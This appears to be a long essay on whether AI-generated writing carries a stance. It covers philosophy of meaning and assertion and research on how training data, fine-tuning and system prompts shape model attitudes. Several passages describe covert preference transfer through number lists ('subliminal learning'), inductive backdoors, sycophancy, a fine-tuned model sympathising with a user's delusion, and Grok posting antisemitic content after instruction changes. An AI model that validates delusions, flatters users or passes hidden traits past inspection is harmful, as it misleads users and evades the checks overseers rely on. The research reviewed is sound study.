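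All four models, including Grok, rated Grokipedia as the less neutral of the two encyclopedias. But they disagreed widely about how many articles were neutral. DeepSeek rated 86.9 per cent of them neutral and Claude only 25 per cent, a gap more than six times as wide as the one between the encyclopedias. When Vlahos and colleagues removed the definition of neutral and repeated the test on 100 pairs, 86 per cent of the ratings did not change, so the models seem to have relied mostly on their own sense of the word. The comparison between encyclopedias is therefore more trustworthy than either percentage. It still reflects how models read these articles, and people may read them differently.

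### One notice, three stances

In none of these comparisons did anyone hold the facts completely fixed. It is easier to do so with a short text. Suppose that the managers of a block of flats need to tell residents about a repair. They could write any of these notices:

1. "The water will be off on Tuesday from 9 a.m. to 1 p.m. while a plumber replaces the main valve. Residents must store any water they need beforehand."
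2. "We are sorry that the water will be off on Tuesday from 9 a.m. to 1 p.m. while a plumber replaces the main valve. Please store any water you need beforehand."
3. "We are pleased that a plumber will replace the main valve on Tuesday. The water will be off for just four hours, from 9 a.m. to 1 p.m., so please store any water you need beforehand."

A resident learns the same time, reason and precaution from each. The three corners of Du Bois's triangle come out differently.

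| | Evaluation | Position | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice 1 | The interruption is routine. | An unnamed authority gives an order. | With the building's rules; residents are people who comply. |
| Notice 2 | The interruption is a burden. | Someone responsible regrets it. | With residents who will have a difficult morning. |
| Notice 3 | The repair is an improvement and the interruption is minor. | Someone is providing a benefit. | With residents who wanted the valve replaced. |

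Very little of this depends on strong language. The word "just" makes four hours sound short, which they may not be for a resident who runs a dialysis machine at home. The third notice also mentions the repair before the interruption, and no count of stance markers would detect that order.

The separation between stance and information is still imperfect. "Must" might lead a resident to expect a penalty, which would be a difference in information, and "We are sorry" reports a feeling that the managers may not have. Writing "please" in all three notices would fix the first problem, but the notices would still differ in how they treat the interruption.

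### Is neutrality a stance?

Hyland and Jiang would not call the first notice neutral, though many readers would. They write that there is no "faceless" writing, since an author who hides behind the findings has also chosen how to appear. Street made a similar argument about literacy, and Kim, in *Challenges to NLS*, credits him with exposing the supposedly neutral model as "just another literacy ideology".

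Part of this argument is right. The managers could have written something else, and a resident who knows that can learn something from their choice. If half the building had objected to the repair, a notice that treated it as routine would effectively favour the other half. Neutrality also requires judgement. Vlahos and colleagues ask for significant viewpoints in fair proportion and no exaggeration of fringe ones, so a writer has to decide which viewpoints are significant. An article on vaccines that gave half its length to people who believe vaccines contain microchips would be even-handed in one sense, but it would fail this standard by exaggerating a fringe view.

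The argument about neutrality shows only that every text has some place on a scale of attitudes, possibly at zero. People then use it to support a different claim, that every text leans in a way readers can detect. That does not follow, just as having a temperature does not make an object hot, and plenty of texts may have no detectable lean.

Writing can be neutral even though it requires judgement. Two editors can agree on which viewpoints matter and write an article that doesn't reveal to either party in a dispute which side they favour. Wikipedia's language editions agree about wars that didn't involve their own speakers, which suggests that something like this happens, although the agreement could also come from editors translating one another's articles.

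Researchers could test whether readers infer different attitudes from texts with the same content by giving each resident one of the three notices at random. They would ask when the water goes off, why, and what to do, and then how the managers regard the interruption and the people it affects. The results would support the claim that utilitarian writing carries a stance if the factual answers match across the three groups but the answers about attitude differ by more than chance would produce. They would contradict it, for notices like these, if all three groups describe the same attitude or merely guess. If the factual answers differ, the notices did not have the same content, and researchers would need to repeat the test with better ones.

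The evidence from human readers is more indirect. Hyland and Jiang cite one study in which the use of hedges predicted how highly assessors rated high-school students' essays, and another in which patterns of stance influenced how tutors judged the rigour of economics papers. So readers respond to these features, but the essays in both studies also differed in what they argued, and a student who hedges well may understand the subject better.

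The test would probably give different results for different genres. A parts-list entry such as "bolt, M6, 20 mm, quantity 4" would very likely fail, because a writer can hardly reword it without changing what it lists. A note below it asking customers to check the box carefully before complaining that something is missing would very likely pass.

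## Can generated text carry a stance if nobody means it?

Suppose the managers of the block of flats stop writing their own notices. Instead, a scheduling program passes the details of each repair to a language model, which writes an email and sends it to the residents before anyone has read it. One email begins, "We are sorry that the water will be off tomorrow." None of the managers is sorry, because none of them knows about the email. If the model isn't sorry either, it is hard to say whose regret the email expresses.

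Du Bois's definition strengthens this worry because it treats stance as the act of a social actor, and people take stances by meaning something with their words. If a model means nothing by its words and nobody else endorses them, the email has no stance, even if it sounds apologetic.

### Marks in the sand

The literary critics Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels gave the best-known defence of the idea that words need an intention in "Against Theory" (1982). Lisa Siraganian retells their example in *Against Theory, now with bots!* (2021). A walker on a beach finds the first stanza of a Wordsworth poem in the sand, and then a wave leaves the second stanza. The walker may suppose that an agent wrote them, such as a living sea or Wordsworth's ghost, or may attribute the marks to a mechanical process such as erosion. If the marks come from erosion, Knapp and Michaels argue, they are only "accidental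 likenesses of language". Knapp and Michaels also discussed computers. Because they thought that language without intention does not exist, they held that the only real issue was the factual question of whether computers can have intentions.

In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors answered no in the paper that called language models "stochastic parrots". In a passage Bender quotes in her 2026 post *Stochastic Parrots*, they wrote that a model's text is "not grounded in communicative intent", because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. This reason fits pretraining better than post-training, in which raters respond to answers as readers. Still, a rater's approval can shape what a model produces without giving it anything to communicate.

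Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) give the most detailed version of the argument in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. In one example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so they naturally take her to mean that. Most people would still judge that Sita said something false, which suggests that her intention settles what she said, even when another interpretation is more reasonable. Similarly, whether "tall" applies to a five-year-old boy of 130 centimetres depends on the comparison the speaker intends. He is quite tall compared with other five-year-olds, but short compared with people in general.

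They then extend the argument to all words. Nothing in a string of letters determines which of countless possible languages it belongs to, so a speaker has to intend one that the audience could recognise. They argue that models have no such intentions, so the models' outputs have no meaning.

This also applies to stance. "Just four hours" implies that four hours is short by some standard, and "unfortunately" implies that something is bad for somebody. If only a speaker's intention can determine what that standard is and who is affected, a notice that nobody intended specifies neither.

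One can challenge the premise that models lack intentions. The blogger anotherpanacea, in *Denotation Without Answerability*, points out that a description of firing neurons doesn't mention intentions either, yet people have them. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, cite an experiment by Marks and Tegmark, who found directions in the internal activity of two LLaMA models that tracked whether a statement was true. When the researchers shifted the activity along those directions, the models treated false statements as true and true statements as false. This looks at least somewhat like belief. But it is still very different from regretting that a resident will have no water, and a reply to the objection would be more secure if it worked even for a model with no mental states.

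### Meaning without an author

Some literary theorists tried to explain texts without appealing to an author long before language models existed. Roland Barthes wrote that "it is language which speaks, not the author", a line that the literary scholar Ted Underwood quotes in *Mapping the Latent Spaces of Culture*. Michel Foucault treated discourse as a system that determines what each kind of persona can say. On this view, "We regret any inconvenience" expresses regret because of its place in the language, whatever the clerk who types it feels. Underwood adds that historians routinely find meaning in nursery rhymes, folktale motifs and ruins, which never had a single author with a clear purpose.

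Other writers think a text's meaning can come from its reader instead of its author. The legal scholars Ronald Collins and David Skover argue in *Robotica* (2018) that American law should protect a computer's output as speech if the people who receive it find it meaningful. They imagine the tide forming a peace symbol in the sand during political unrest, and think it makes no difference whether a person or the ocean made it. Siraganian objects that the law would then have to protect a phone assistant that answered every question with a conspiracy theory, if the average person found this useful or valuable. She also argues that anyone who reads marks as words has already assumed an intention behind them.

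Her legal objection concerns what deserves protection, not whether readers find an attitude in a text. The claim about reading is more relevant, and the critic Stanley Fish made a similar prediction. He wrote that people who learn that erosion carved "help" into a rock will lose all interest in interpreting it. Chatbot users, however, go on interpreting answers they know a program produced.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain this with the example of an ant whose trail in the sand happens to resemble the sentence about the bat. A passer-by automatically reads the trail as English, in effect pretending that a competent speaker wrote it, but will admit when pressed that it means nothing. They call what readers find in such cases "ersatz meaning", and they accept that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from it. So the two sides agree that readers interpret generated text, but disagree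 about whether what readers find is meaning in the strict sense.

Another reply is that generated text gets its meaning from the people who wrote the training text. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful even though the photocopier intends nothing, and the philosopher Harvey Lederman and the linguist Kyle Mahowald suggest that a model's output may derive its meaning in a similar way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a model, unlike a photocopier, does not preserve anyone's text. The comparison works best for stock phrases such as "We regret any inconvenience", which models often reproduce word for word. Even then, "we" has to refer to new people, and copying the phrase does not give it a new referent.

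Leif Weatherby's book *Language Machines* (2025) presents models as demonstrating the older theories in practice. Farrell (2025) explains the argument in *Cultural theory was right about the death of the author*. A model learns only how pieces of text relate to each other, yet it produces recognisable language, so language must to a considerable extent work as a system of its own. Weatherby separates poetry, the capacity of language to form new combinations, from a poem, which unites poetry with an intention. He says a model can write poetry, but only a person can write a poem. In Farrell's summary, languages and models can have biases but not goals. The claim about goals is difficult to square with models that carry out long tasks as agents, but the claim about biases does not depend on it and is the one that matters for stance.

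Weatherby also gives an example of a model conveying a stance in this way. When he asked a model about a colleague's book on the philosopher Theodor Adorno and mathematics, it kept bringing up the idea that mathematics is "socially constructed", which isn't the colleague's view. Weatherby guesses that scholars who write about Adorno and mathematics often make this claim, and that far-right writers who attack Adorno's circle for relativism also discuss it a lot. If he is right, the model reproduced what he calls a "semantic package" and, without anyone intending it, attached an attitude to the book that its author does not share. But he did not trace the answer back to the training text, so it may have been an ordinary mistake.

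A commenter on Farrell's essay, who had studied semiotics at Bologna when Umberto Eco taught there, objected that structuralists had already run into trouble with this approach, because they found that understanding even very simple sentences required guessing what the other person was trying to say.

The way companies turned language models into chatbots supports the commenter. If a user types "Write to my tenant about the leak" into a model that has only been pretrained, it may continue with another instruction, because people write lists of instructions. Instruction tuning, a part of post-training, teaches the model to treat those words as someone else's request and answer it. In *The Empirical Triumph of Theory*, Underwood (2023) observes that models perform better when they learn to distinguish their own language from an interlocutor's. He concludes that ChatGPT had to reconstruct a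 provisional "author-function". This is Foucault's term for the role that the idea of an author plays in how people classify and read texts, a role that can exist without a mind to fill it.

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) describe the apparent speaker of generated text as a range of possible characters. They compare a chatbot to a performer in improvised theatre who hasn't yet settled on a part. When a model is asked to write an email, many characters initially fit the request, including a brisk letting agent and an apologetic landlord. Each word the model adds makes some of them less likely, and few brisk agents remain after "We are so sorry". Shanahan and colleagues admit that the role-play metaphor is imperfect, but it suggests that the regret belongs to the landlord, as jealousy belongs to Othello and not to the actor.

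Knapp and Michaels could rightly reply that Shakespeare meant Othello to be jealous, whereas nobody planned the landlord. But an audience can recognise Othello's jealousy without knowing who wrote the play, and the residents can recognise the landlord's regret from the words alone. Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Hermeneutics*, similarly hold that a model's output always comes from a particular perspective, but they warn against crediting the model with human intentions. That perspective depends on how people trained and instructed the model.

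### Who answers for a generated sentence?

Taking a stance usually means being answerable for it. If the managers write that the water will be back by one o'clock, a resident can hold them to it. Philosophers discuss this as assertion, the act of presenting something as true, which is close to what linguists call epistemic stance. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* lists four ways to define assertion: by the norms that govern it, by its effects, by its causes or by the commitments that accompany it. The choice of definition matters here because an automated email can easily have the effects of an assertion without the usual causes.

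Williams and Bayne set out the case that chatbots assert. Makers tune many chatbots to be accurate, so informing people is arguably part of these chatbots' function. Chatbots also switch between stating, asking and storytelling, and they defend their statements or withdraw them when a user shows they are wrong. The opposing case is that chatbots may not understand their sentences, have beliefs and intentions, keep track of what the listener thinks, or stand in the right relation to the norms of assertion.

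Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn develop the point about norms in *AI assertion*, arguing that an asserter must be open to sanction by the people it deals with. Those people have to keep track of its credibility, it has to be sensitive to this, and losing credibility has to be bad for it. They imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough reports, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It responds to criticism but has no interests that criticism could harm, so it seems wrong to say that it asserts the temperature. They think the same is true of chatbots.

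Even if a model doesn't assert anything itself, it may speak for someone who does. Philip Nickel proposed in 2013 that responsibility for artificial speech lies with people or companies, or with nobody. In his example, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to a shop for flour, and the request she makes there is his. Williams and Bayne think this could at most cover cases where an organisation has endorsed a system's output in advance, such as a police department that lets a system issue traffic fines. The managers' automated emails look like such a case, but a general chatbot's answers don't, because usually nobody at the company has a view on the user's question for the chatbot to pass on.

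In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr argues that no one is answerable for some of what chatbots say. He imagines an advanced home assistant called Alexa 2.0. If a customer orders chocolate through it and receives socks, Amazon owes the customer an apology. But if it wrongly tells the customer that the sun is shining, Löhr thinks neither Amazon nor the engineers are answerable for that statement, even though an assertion normally gives its particular hearer a right to complain to the speaker. He would rather broaden responsibility to include chatbots than conclude that they do not speak. His argument relies heavily on the assistant continuing to learn in the customer's home, which lets the company blame mistakes on that learning. This excuse is weaker for a model whose internal numbers stay fixed during use, although its makers still can't foresee each sentence.

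Two further accounts hold that chatbots do not fully assert anything. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats a conversation with a chatbot as make-believe in which the chatbot is a prop, like a cardboard box that children use as a fire engine. Williams and Bayne think this makes chatbots seem too much like calculators. They instead compare chatbots to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today. She has only some of the abilities that assertion requires, and those only partly, so they call her answer "proto-assertion".

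The accounts give different answers about who is answerable for a sentence that no person has checked.

| Account | What the chatbot does | Who is answerable |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion on a less human-centred definition | Asserts | The chatbot, in whatever sense the new definition allows |
| Proxy | Speaks on someone's behalf | The person or organisation it speaks for |
| Responsibility gap | Seems to assert | Nobody, unless we extend responsibility to chatbots |
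| Make-believe | Serves as a prop | No speaker, though people remain responsible for how they use the output |
| Proto-assertion | Does some of what an asserter does | The chatbot at most in part, like a small child whom adults correct |

The question is easier in much everyday writing. A manager who reads the draft and sends it is answerable for it, as people are for greeting cards they sign with verses they didn't write. The residents can complain to her about the word "just" in front of "four hours", even if she didn't notice it and doesn't think four hours is short.

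### Held, displayed and inferred stance

The manager with the unnoticed "just" has sent an attitude that she does not have. To describe cases like hers, it helps to separate three things that people call a stance:

- A held stance is an attitude that somebody actually has, such as the belief that four hours is short.
- A displayed stance is the attitude that the wording shows, according to the conventions that its readers share.
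- An inferred stance is the attitude that a particular reader takes the text, or the person behind it, to express.

The stance a text displays, the stance its writer holds and the stance a reader infers often differ, even when a person wrote the text. A manager who is secretly pleased about a repair may write "We are sorry", displaying regret she does not feel. A resident who has received twenty such apologies may infer that the manager is indifferent.

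The argument from intention applies most directly to held stance. If models have no attitudes, nobody holds the regret expressed in the automated email, and it would be a mistake to say that the model sympathises with the residents or wants to win them over.

It also threatens displayed stance, because Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that conventions alone can give text its meaning. Any string of letters has a meaning in some possible language, and in one of them "sorry" means "delighted". But the residents all read the same actual language, so they will broadly agree on what attitude "We are sorry" displays. Hattiangadi and Schoubye may call this ersatz meaning, but it is stable enough for thousands of readers to pick up the same attitude.

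A further argument is that models respond to statistical patterns and not to meaning. Suppose the training text had come from a community whose words had the same grammar and patterns as English but entirely different meanings. Training would have produced exactly the same model. This seems correct. In English, though, people tend to write "we are sorry" when something has gone wrong for the reader, so a model that has learned the pattern will put the phrase where English readers expect an apology.

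Defenders of the argument from intention do not deny that readers infer a stance from text, and some rely on it. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the paper by Bender, Gebru and their co-authors, warns that the "ersatz fluency" of models is risky because people readily take strings in their own language to be what some person or group meant to communicate. David Manheim quotes the warning in *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*. Henrickson and Meroño-Peñuela, who study how people interpret computer-generated text, describe a "hermeneutic contract" in which readers assume that an author has produced something meaningful and relevant.

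The claim that stances circulate through text depends on many readers inferring roughly the same stance from a text. One resident's private reading of an email would not spread far, so shared conventions must also play a part. Nobody has to hold the stance at the start. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) considers the parallel idea that the attitudes behind an assertion may make no difference to how its recipients gain knowledge from it. A passenger can learn the gate number from an airport loudspeaker whether an employee or a computer makes the announcement. Similarly, a resident can learn from an email that mild regret is the usual response to a repair. Experiments are needed to find out whether the resident then comes to feel that regret.

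The objection is stronger for alignment, the side of Du Bois's triangle that joins the writer and the reader. An apology invites its readers to side with someone who regrets what happened, and there is no such person behind the automated email. Monti, in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, likewise denies that chatbots are proper communicative agents, but holds that they affect the communicative agency of the people who talk with them. Residents who discover how the managers produced the apology probably won't lose interest in it the way Fish's walker loses interest in the rock. They are more likely to infer that the managers could not be bothered to apologise themselves, a stance that the wording does not display.

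## How does a stance get into a model?

When a model opens a repair notice with an apology, many people's choices have shaped that apology, even if nobody means it. People wrote the notices in the training text, raters preferred some drafts to others, a company wrote rules and standing instructions, and a manager typed a request. Murray-Rust and colleagues treat these as layers, each of which inherits material from the one below and may try to correct it. Within each layer, they distinguish the position its makers hold, the position its makers intend the model to take, and the position the model actually takes.

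Makers' intentions, their positions and what their models do can differ a lot. The makers of C4, a large collection of web pages for training models, wanted to filter out harmful text, but their filter also removed African-American English and LGBTQ text. Makers' positions are the hardest of the three to learn about. Companies publish their intentions and outside auditors measure what models do, but Murray-Rust and colleagues note that published statements about makers mostly describe people in weak positions, such as raters.

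They object to the word "bias" because open-ended writing has no standard to deviate from. The objection also applies where a standard seems available, because somebody had to choose it. If a website requires users to register under their real names, an auditor can measure whether its checks reject one group's names more often than another's. But the website's owners have already decided what counts as a real name and that people need one, and measuring error rates can't settle those questions.

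Researchers can study what changes a model's stance without identifying a neutral point. They compare a model before and after some training, or compare its answers to the same question in two languages. Most of the evidence below comes from such comparisons, so it shows how stances differ from one another but not how far any of them is from neutral.

### Training text

The Chinese Communist Party's Publicity Department scripts articles that newspapers then print. In *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched CulturaX, a public collection of training text, for wording from about 530,000 of these articles and 199,000 more from an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. More than 3.1 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, or 1.64 per cent, shared long sequences of words with the articles, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language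 Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 per cent depending on the name. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the wording.

To test whether such text changes a model, Waight and colleagues continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, an open model trained on little Chinese text, on three sets of documents: scripted news, unscripted news from state-controlled outlets on the same topics and dates, and general Chinese web text. After 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80 per cent of the model's answers to questions about China were more favourable to the government than the original model's. The other two sets had weaker effects in the same direction. The original model answered in Chinese that China is an autocracy. After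 64,000 scripted articles it answered that China is a democracy, and after 64,000 unscripted ones it described a hybrid system.

Both kinds of news covered the same topics at the same time, so subject matter alone cannot explain the gap between them. The scripted articles may also have included different facts, however, so the experiment does not completely isolate stance.

Nobody outside the companies can retrain a commercial model in this way, so Waight and colleagues compared languages instead. Nine research assistants read pairs of GPT-3.5 answers to the same question, one prompted in Chinese and one in English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese-prompted answer more favourable to China's government 75.3 per cent of the time, but only about half the time when the question had nothing to do with China. The group also examined 37 countries that are each home to at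 least 70 per cent of a language's speakers. The less free a country's press was, the more favourably models tended to describe its government in its own language relative to English.

That last result is a correlation, and the Chinese-English gap has other possible causes. People who write in Chinese may think better of China on average, even without scripts. Waight and colleagues argue that state control of the media explains their results as a whole better than the alternatives do. The models in the article are now old, but the researchers repeated three of the six studies, including both language comparisons, on the newest models available at publication.

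State media makes up more of the available text in some languages than in others. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which presents a collection of 118 million state media articles, puts its share at up to 17.8 per cent of all web data in Uyghur. Developers can try to remove it. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model built to serve languages more equally, whose developers filtered its Russian-language data by topic. They reasoned that Russian law suppresses alternative views on those topics, so the web gives a false picture of what Russian speakers think. The argument is sensible, but it illustrates why Murray-Rust and colleagues talk of positions, because developers who keep the text favour the Russian state's view, while those who remove it favour their own judgement of which topics the state has distorted.

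The company that makes a model also seems to matter. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) had popular models describe prominent political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, and identified the moral judgements in the descriptions. The judgements differed between models from different regions, and between languages within a single model. American models differed mainly on progressive values, and the Chinese models split between those aimed at an international public and those aimed at a domestic one. The title's claim is stronger than the comparison supports, because companies differ in their training text, raters and rules all at once. The differences between languages within one model are easier to interpret, since the maker is the same.

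### Dry answers that change a model's politics

In post-training, companies often use a reward model, a program that learns from raters' choices to score answers. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues trained reward models on popular truthfulness datasets and found that the models tended to lean left politically (*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, 2024). Existing open-source reward models, trained on ordinary human preferences, also leaned left, and the larger ones leaned further. A developer who trained a reward model only for truthfulness would therefore also get a political lean, perhaps because the datasets are slanted or because the model already associated accurate statements with left-leaning prose.

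Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, studied the same problem with fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. They had Claude Opus 4 answer 200 economics questions in dry academic prose, once from a right-leaning perspective and once from a left-leaning one. The answers were factually defensible and never mentioned parties or politicians. They trained copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on one set or the other, then asked them about unrelated subjects such as criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste. A judge model rated each response on a scale from 0 (right) to 1 (left).

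| Training answers | Examples | Average shift on other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning economics | 200 | 0.168 to the left |
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | 0.186 to the right |
| Left-leaning business and finance advice | 62 | 0.131 to the left |
| Right-leaning business and finance advice | 62 | 0.135 to the right |
| Workplace advice on hiring, reviews and conflicts | 50 | 0.152 to the left |

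The answers in the last three rows are close to utilitarian writing. The business answers covered topics like pricing and revenue forecasts. The workplace answers tended to treat an individual's complaint as a structural problem and to focus on the affected employee's perspective, which a human resources consultant might do without considering it political. A set of deliberately balanced economics answers also moved the model to the right of where it began, which makes it hard to use the original model as the neutral point.

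Three other judge models, two of them from companies other than OpenAI, produced nearly the same scores, and the pattern also appeared when the models had to choose between two fixed answers. But the effect varied in size. An open model, Gemma-3 12B, moved only 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data halved the leftward shift and removed most of the rightward one. Graham and colleagues also found that the right-leaning economics model gave more extreme answers to leading questions from both political directions, so fine-tuning had shifted its politics and also partly weakened its general restraint.

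Another of their experiments came closer to holding the information fixed. They wrote scientifically accurate answers to 100 food-safety questions, then rewrote them in the voice of a wellness magazine, keeping the content but framing it in terms of purity and contamination. They then tested how firmly each trained model corrected users who described dangerous delusions. The original GPT-4.1 scored 0.74 out of 1, and the model trained on the wellness version scored 0.58. When a user blamed a 5G mast for intrusive thoughts, the original model corrected the idea, while the wellness model sympathised and called the wish to take "decisive action" understandable.

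This is the best evidence here that a model can learn a stance from the manner of a text, since the advice about food stayed the same. The credulity scores need more caution. The wellness model's score rose by 0.48 on health questions, but it also moved by 0.27 on control questions, where it should not have changed. Some of the measured shift may therefore be the judge's reaction to a gushing style.

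Training text can also suggest who is writing. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained a model to give outdated names for birds. According to Terry's summary in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), the model then behaved as if it were from the nineteenth century in general, for example by naming the electric telegraph as a major recent invention. In ordinary text, the people who use such names mostly lived in the nineteenth century, so training that makes the names more probable can also make the rest of that period's outlook more probable. The role-play account describes how a prompt rules out some characters for the length of a conversation, and fine-tuning seems able to rule them out permanently.

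Terry's experiment suggests that not every association works like this. He trained one copy of the model Qwen2.5-32B to name favourite sports teams from the American South and another to name teams from coastal states, with just under 100 examples each. He predicted that the first would become more conservative and the second more liberal, but both changed in much the same way. They supported gun rights more than the original model did, which is a conservative position, but often gave the lowest possible rating to ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, which is not a conservative one. When he asked one of them to explain its full support for abortion, it replied "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection". Terry suggests that the training may simply have taught the models to state opinions, or made them less coherent.

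### Preferences hidden in numbers

Graham and colleagues used Claude to write training data for a GPT model partly to avoid subliminal learning, an effect that Cloud and colleagues named in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experimental design. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every response that contains anything else. They then train a "student", a copy of the same original model without the instruction, on the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before training. In one of Nief and colleagues' own runs, training on 10,000 such lists raised the share of answers mentioning wolves from 8.9 to 50.4 per cent.

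It helps to see why this can happen between copies of one model. Engineers call a model's internal numbers its weights. Suppose the instruction has about the same effect as adding a small change *d* to the weights. On any prompt, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by roughly *Jd*, where the matrix *J* records how sensitive each output is to each weight. Training the student to shrink the squared difference moves its weights in the direction *J*ᵀ*Jd*. The overlap between that movement and *d* is

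*d*ᵀ*J*ᵀ*Jd* = |*Jd*|²

and a square cannot be negative. So a small step towards imitating the teacher on any subject, including lists of numbers, either moves the student towards the teacher's change or has no effect on it. The argument fails if the student started from different weights, because its *J* would then be different.

A person who studied the lists would learn nothing about cats, though they could recognise that the wellness answers were gushing or that the bird names were old. Subliminal learning is therefore mainly a fact about networks that share weights. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) tested whether the lists carry a hidden meaning, for instance whether a model instructed to love cats writes more nines because cats have nine lives. They added random noise to the weights of both teacher and student, which should have drowned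 out the signal if it depended on learned associations. Instead, the shift in preference became 1.9 times as large in one model and 1.3 times as large in another. They accept that this doesn't show noise is the only cause.

Meaning may still affect which traits the student acquires. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that training often raises the probability of both the teacher's trait and related traits. This could happen even if the numbers mean nothing, because networks tend to represent similar things in similar ways.

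Researchers disagree about how closely related the teacher and student models must be. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between a Qwen model and an OLMo model for cats, dogs or tigers. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran far more trials on smaller models and found some. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97 per cent of students gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did, with a median rise of 35.3 percentage points among them. Between Pythia and OLMo models, 14 per cent did, with a median rise of 2.5 points. A shared origin makes transfer much stronger but isn't necessary. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random draws that kept only how often each number occurred, 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer in Pythia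 models remained.

The effect can also be fragile. The student that mentioned wolves in half its answers had the same system prompt in training and testing. When it was tested without a system prompt, it mentioned them in 12.9 per cent of answers. Nief and colleagues found the effect when they trained a small add-on to the network, a common shortcut called LoRA, but not when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues have since produced it while training all the weights, so the title of Nief and colleagues' paper is too strong.

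For a report about stance, the most serious limit of these tests is that they don't establish whether the student has picked up an attitude. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that when a teacher loves owls and the student then names owls, the student may have acquired the preference or merely the concept. Still, companies often train new models on the output of older ones, sometimes from the same base. Tang and colleagues found that preferences pass more consistently when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for each next word. Someone who checked the text for slant could not see a preference passed on this way.

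### Rules from companies and governments

Developers also set stances on purpose. In its public Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to take an objective point of view by default. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to give balanced information on contested political questions and generally not to volunteer opinions on the most divisive ones. Murray-Rust and colleagues think that companies present such positions as if they came from nowhere, and they cite evidence that models commonly fail to follow their constitutions. A rule about divisive issues also gives little guidance on smaller ones, such as whether a notice to residents should treat four hours without water as trivial.

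In July 2025, US President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It directs federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma that models should not favour. Guidance from the White House budget office in December 2025 gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The order does not ban the sale of other models.

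The order's example supplies a standard for judging bias, which people usually leave unstated when they use the word, and a different administration could choose a different example. But the order also lets vendors comply by disclosing ideological judgements, such as by publishing a model's system prompt. This is surprisingly close to what Murray-Rust and colleagues want, which is for makers to state a position so that others can contest it.

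China directly regulates the content of generative AI. Its interim measures, in force since August 2023, require services for the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion of state power. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 covers training data as well as answers. Waight and colleagues note that when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the model's output aligned closely with the government's political preferences. These rules apply to companies that offer services in China, but state media can influence models anywhere, without officials having to contact the developers, if those developers collect text from the open web.

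### Instructions and conversation

A company can change a system prompt in minutes, but changing the training text means retraining the model. Murray-Rust and colleagues think the system prompt is the layer that looks most like a statement of position. They also cite an audit in which how the context was framed explained about 90 per cent of the variation in models' answers to a political questionnaire.

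Changing a model's system prompt can quickly change the stances it expresses, as two episodes with xAI's model Grok show. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI acknowledged an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and began publishing its system prompts. In July, the company added an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days, Grok was posting antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed a set of instructions, including one to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, which it said had left Grok open to the views of extremist users. The company reversed both changes within days, but many people had already read the posts.

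Instructions can have narrower effects than training. Graham and colleagues put five of their economics answers into the system prompt of the original GPT-4.1 instead of training on them. This reproduced most of the shift that training had produced on new economics questions, but the right-leaning examples had little effect on other subjects. A system prompt may therefore be better at setting a stance on the subjects it mentions than at changing a model's general outlook, although the July instruction to Grok was broad and had broad effects.

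The final layer is the conversation, where users can ask for a stance outright but also supply one without noticing. The language of the request makes a difference, as the Chinese and English prompts showed. Waight and colleagues found the same gap when they used real questions that Chinese speakers had put to ChatGPT or posted on question-and-answer sites. Models also tend to agree with the person they are answering, which researchers call sycophancy. A manager who types "the residents are complaining again" before asking for a notice has already judged the residents, and may not recognise her own judgement in the draft.

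## What stances appear when models do ordinary writing?

If a manager types "the residents are complaining again" into a prompt, she can't easily tell how much of the irritation in the model's draft is her own. Researchers can find out what a model contributes by sending it many neutral requests and checking which side its answers favor.

### From opinion surveys to writing requests

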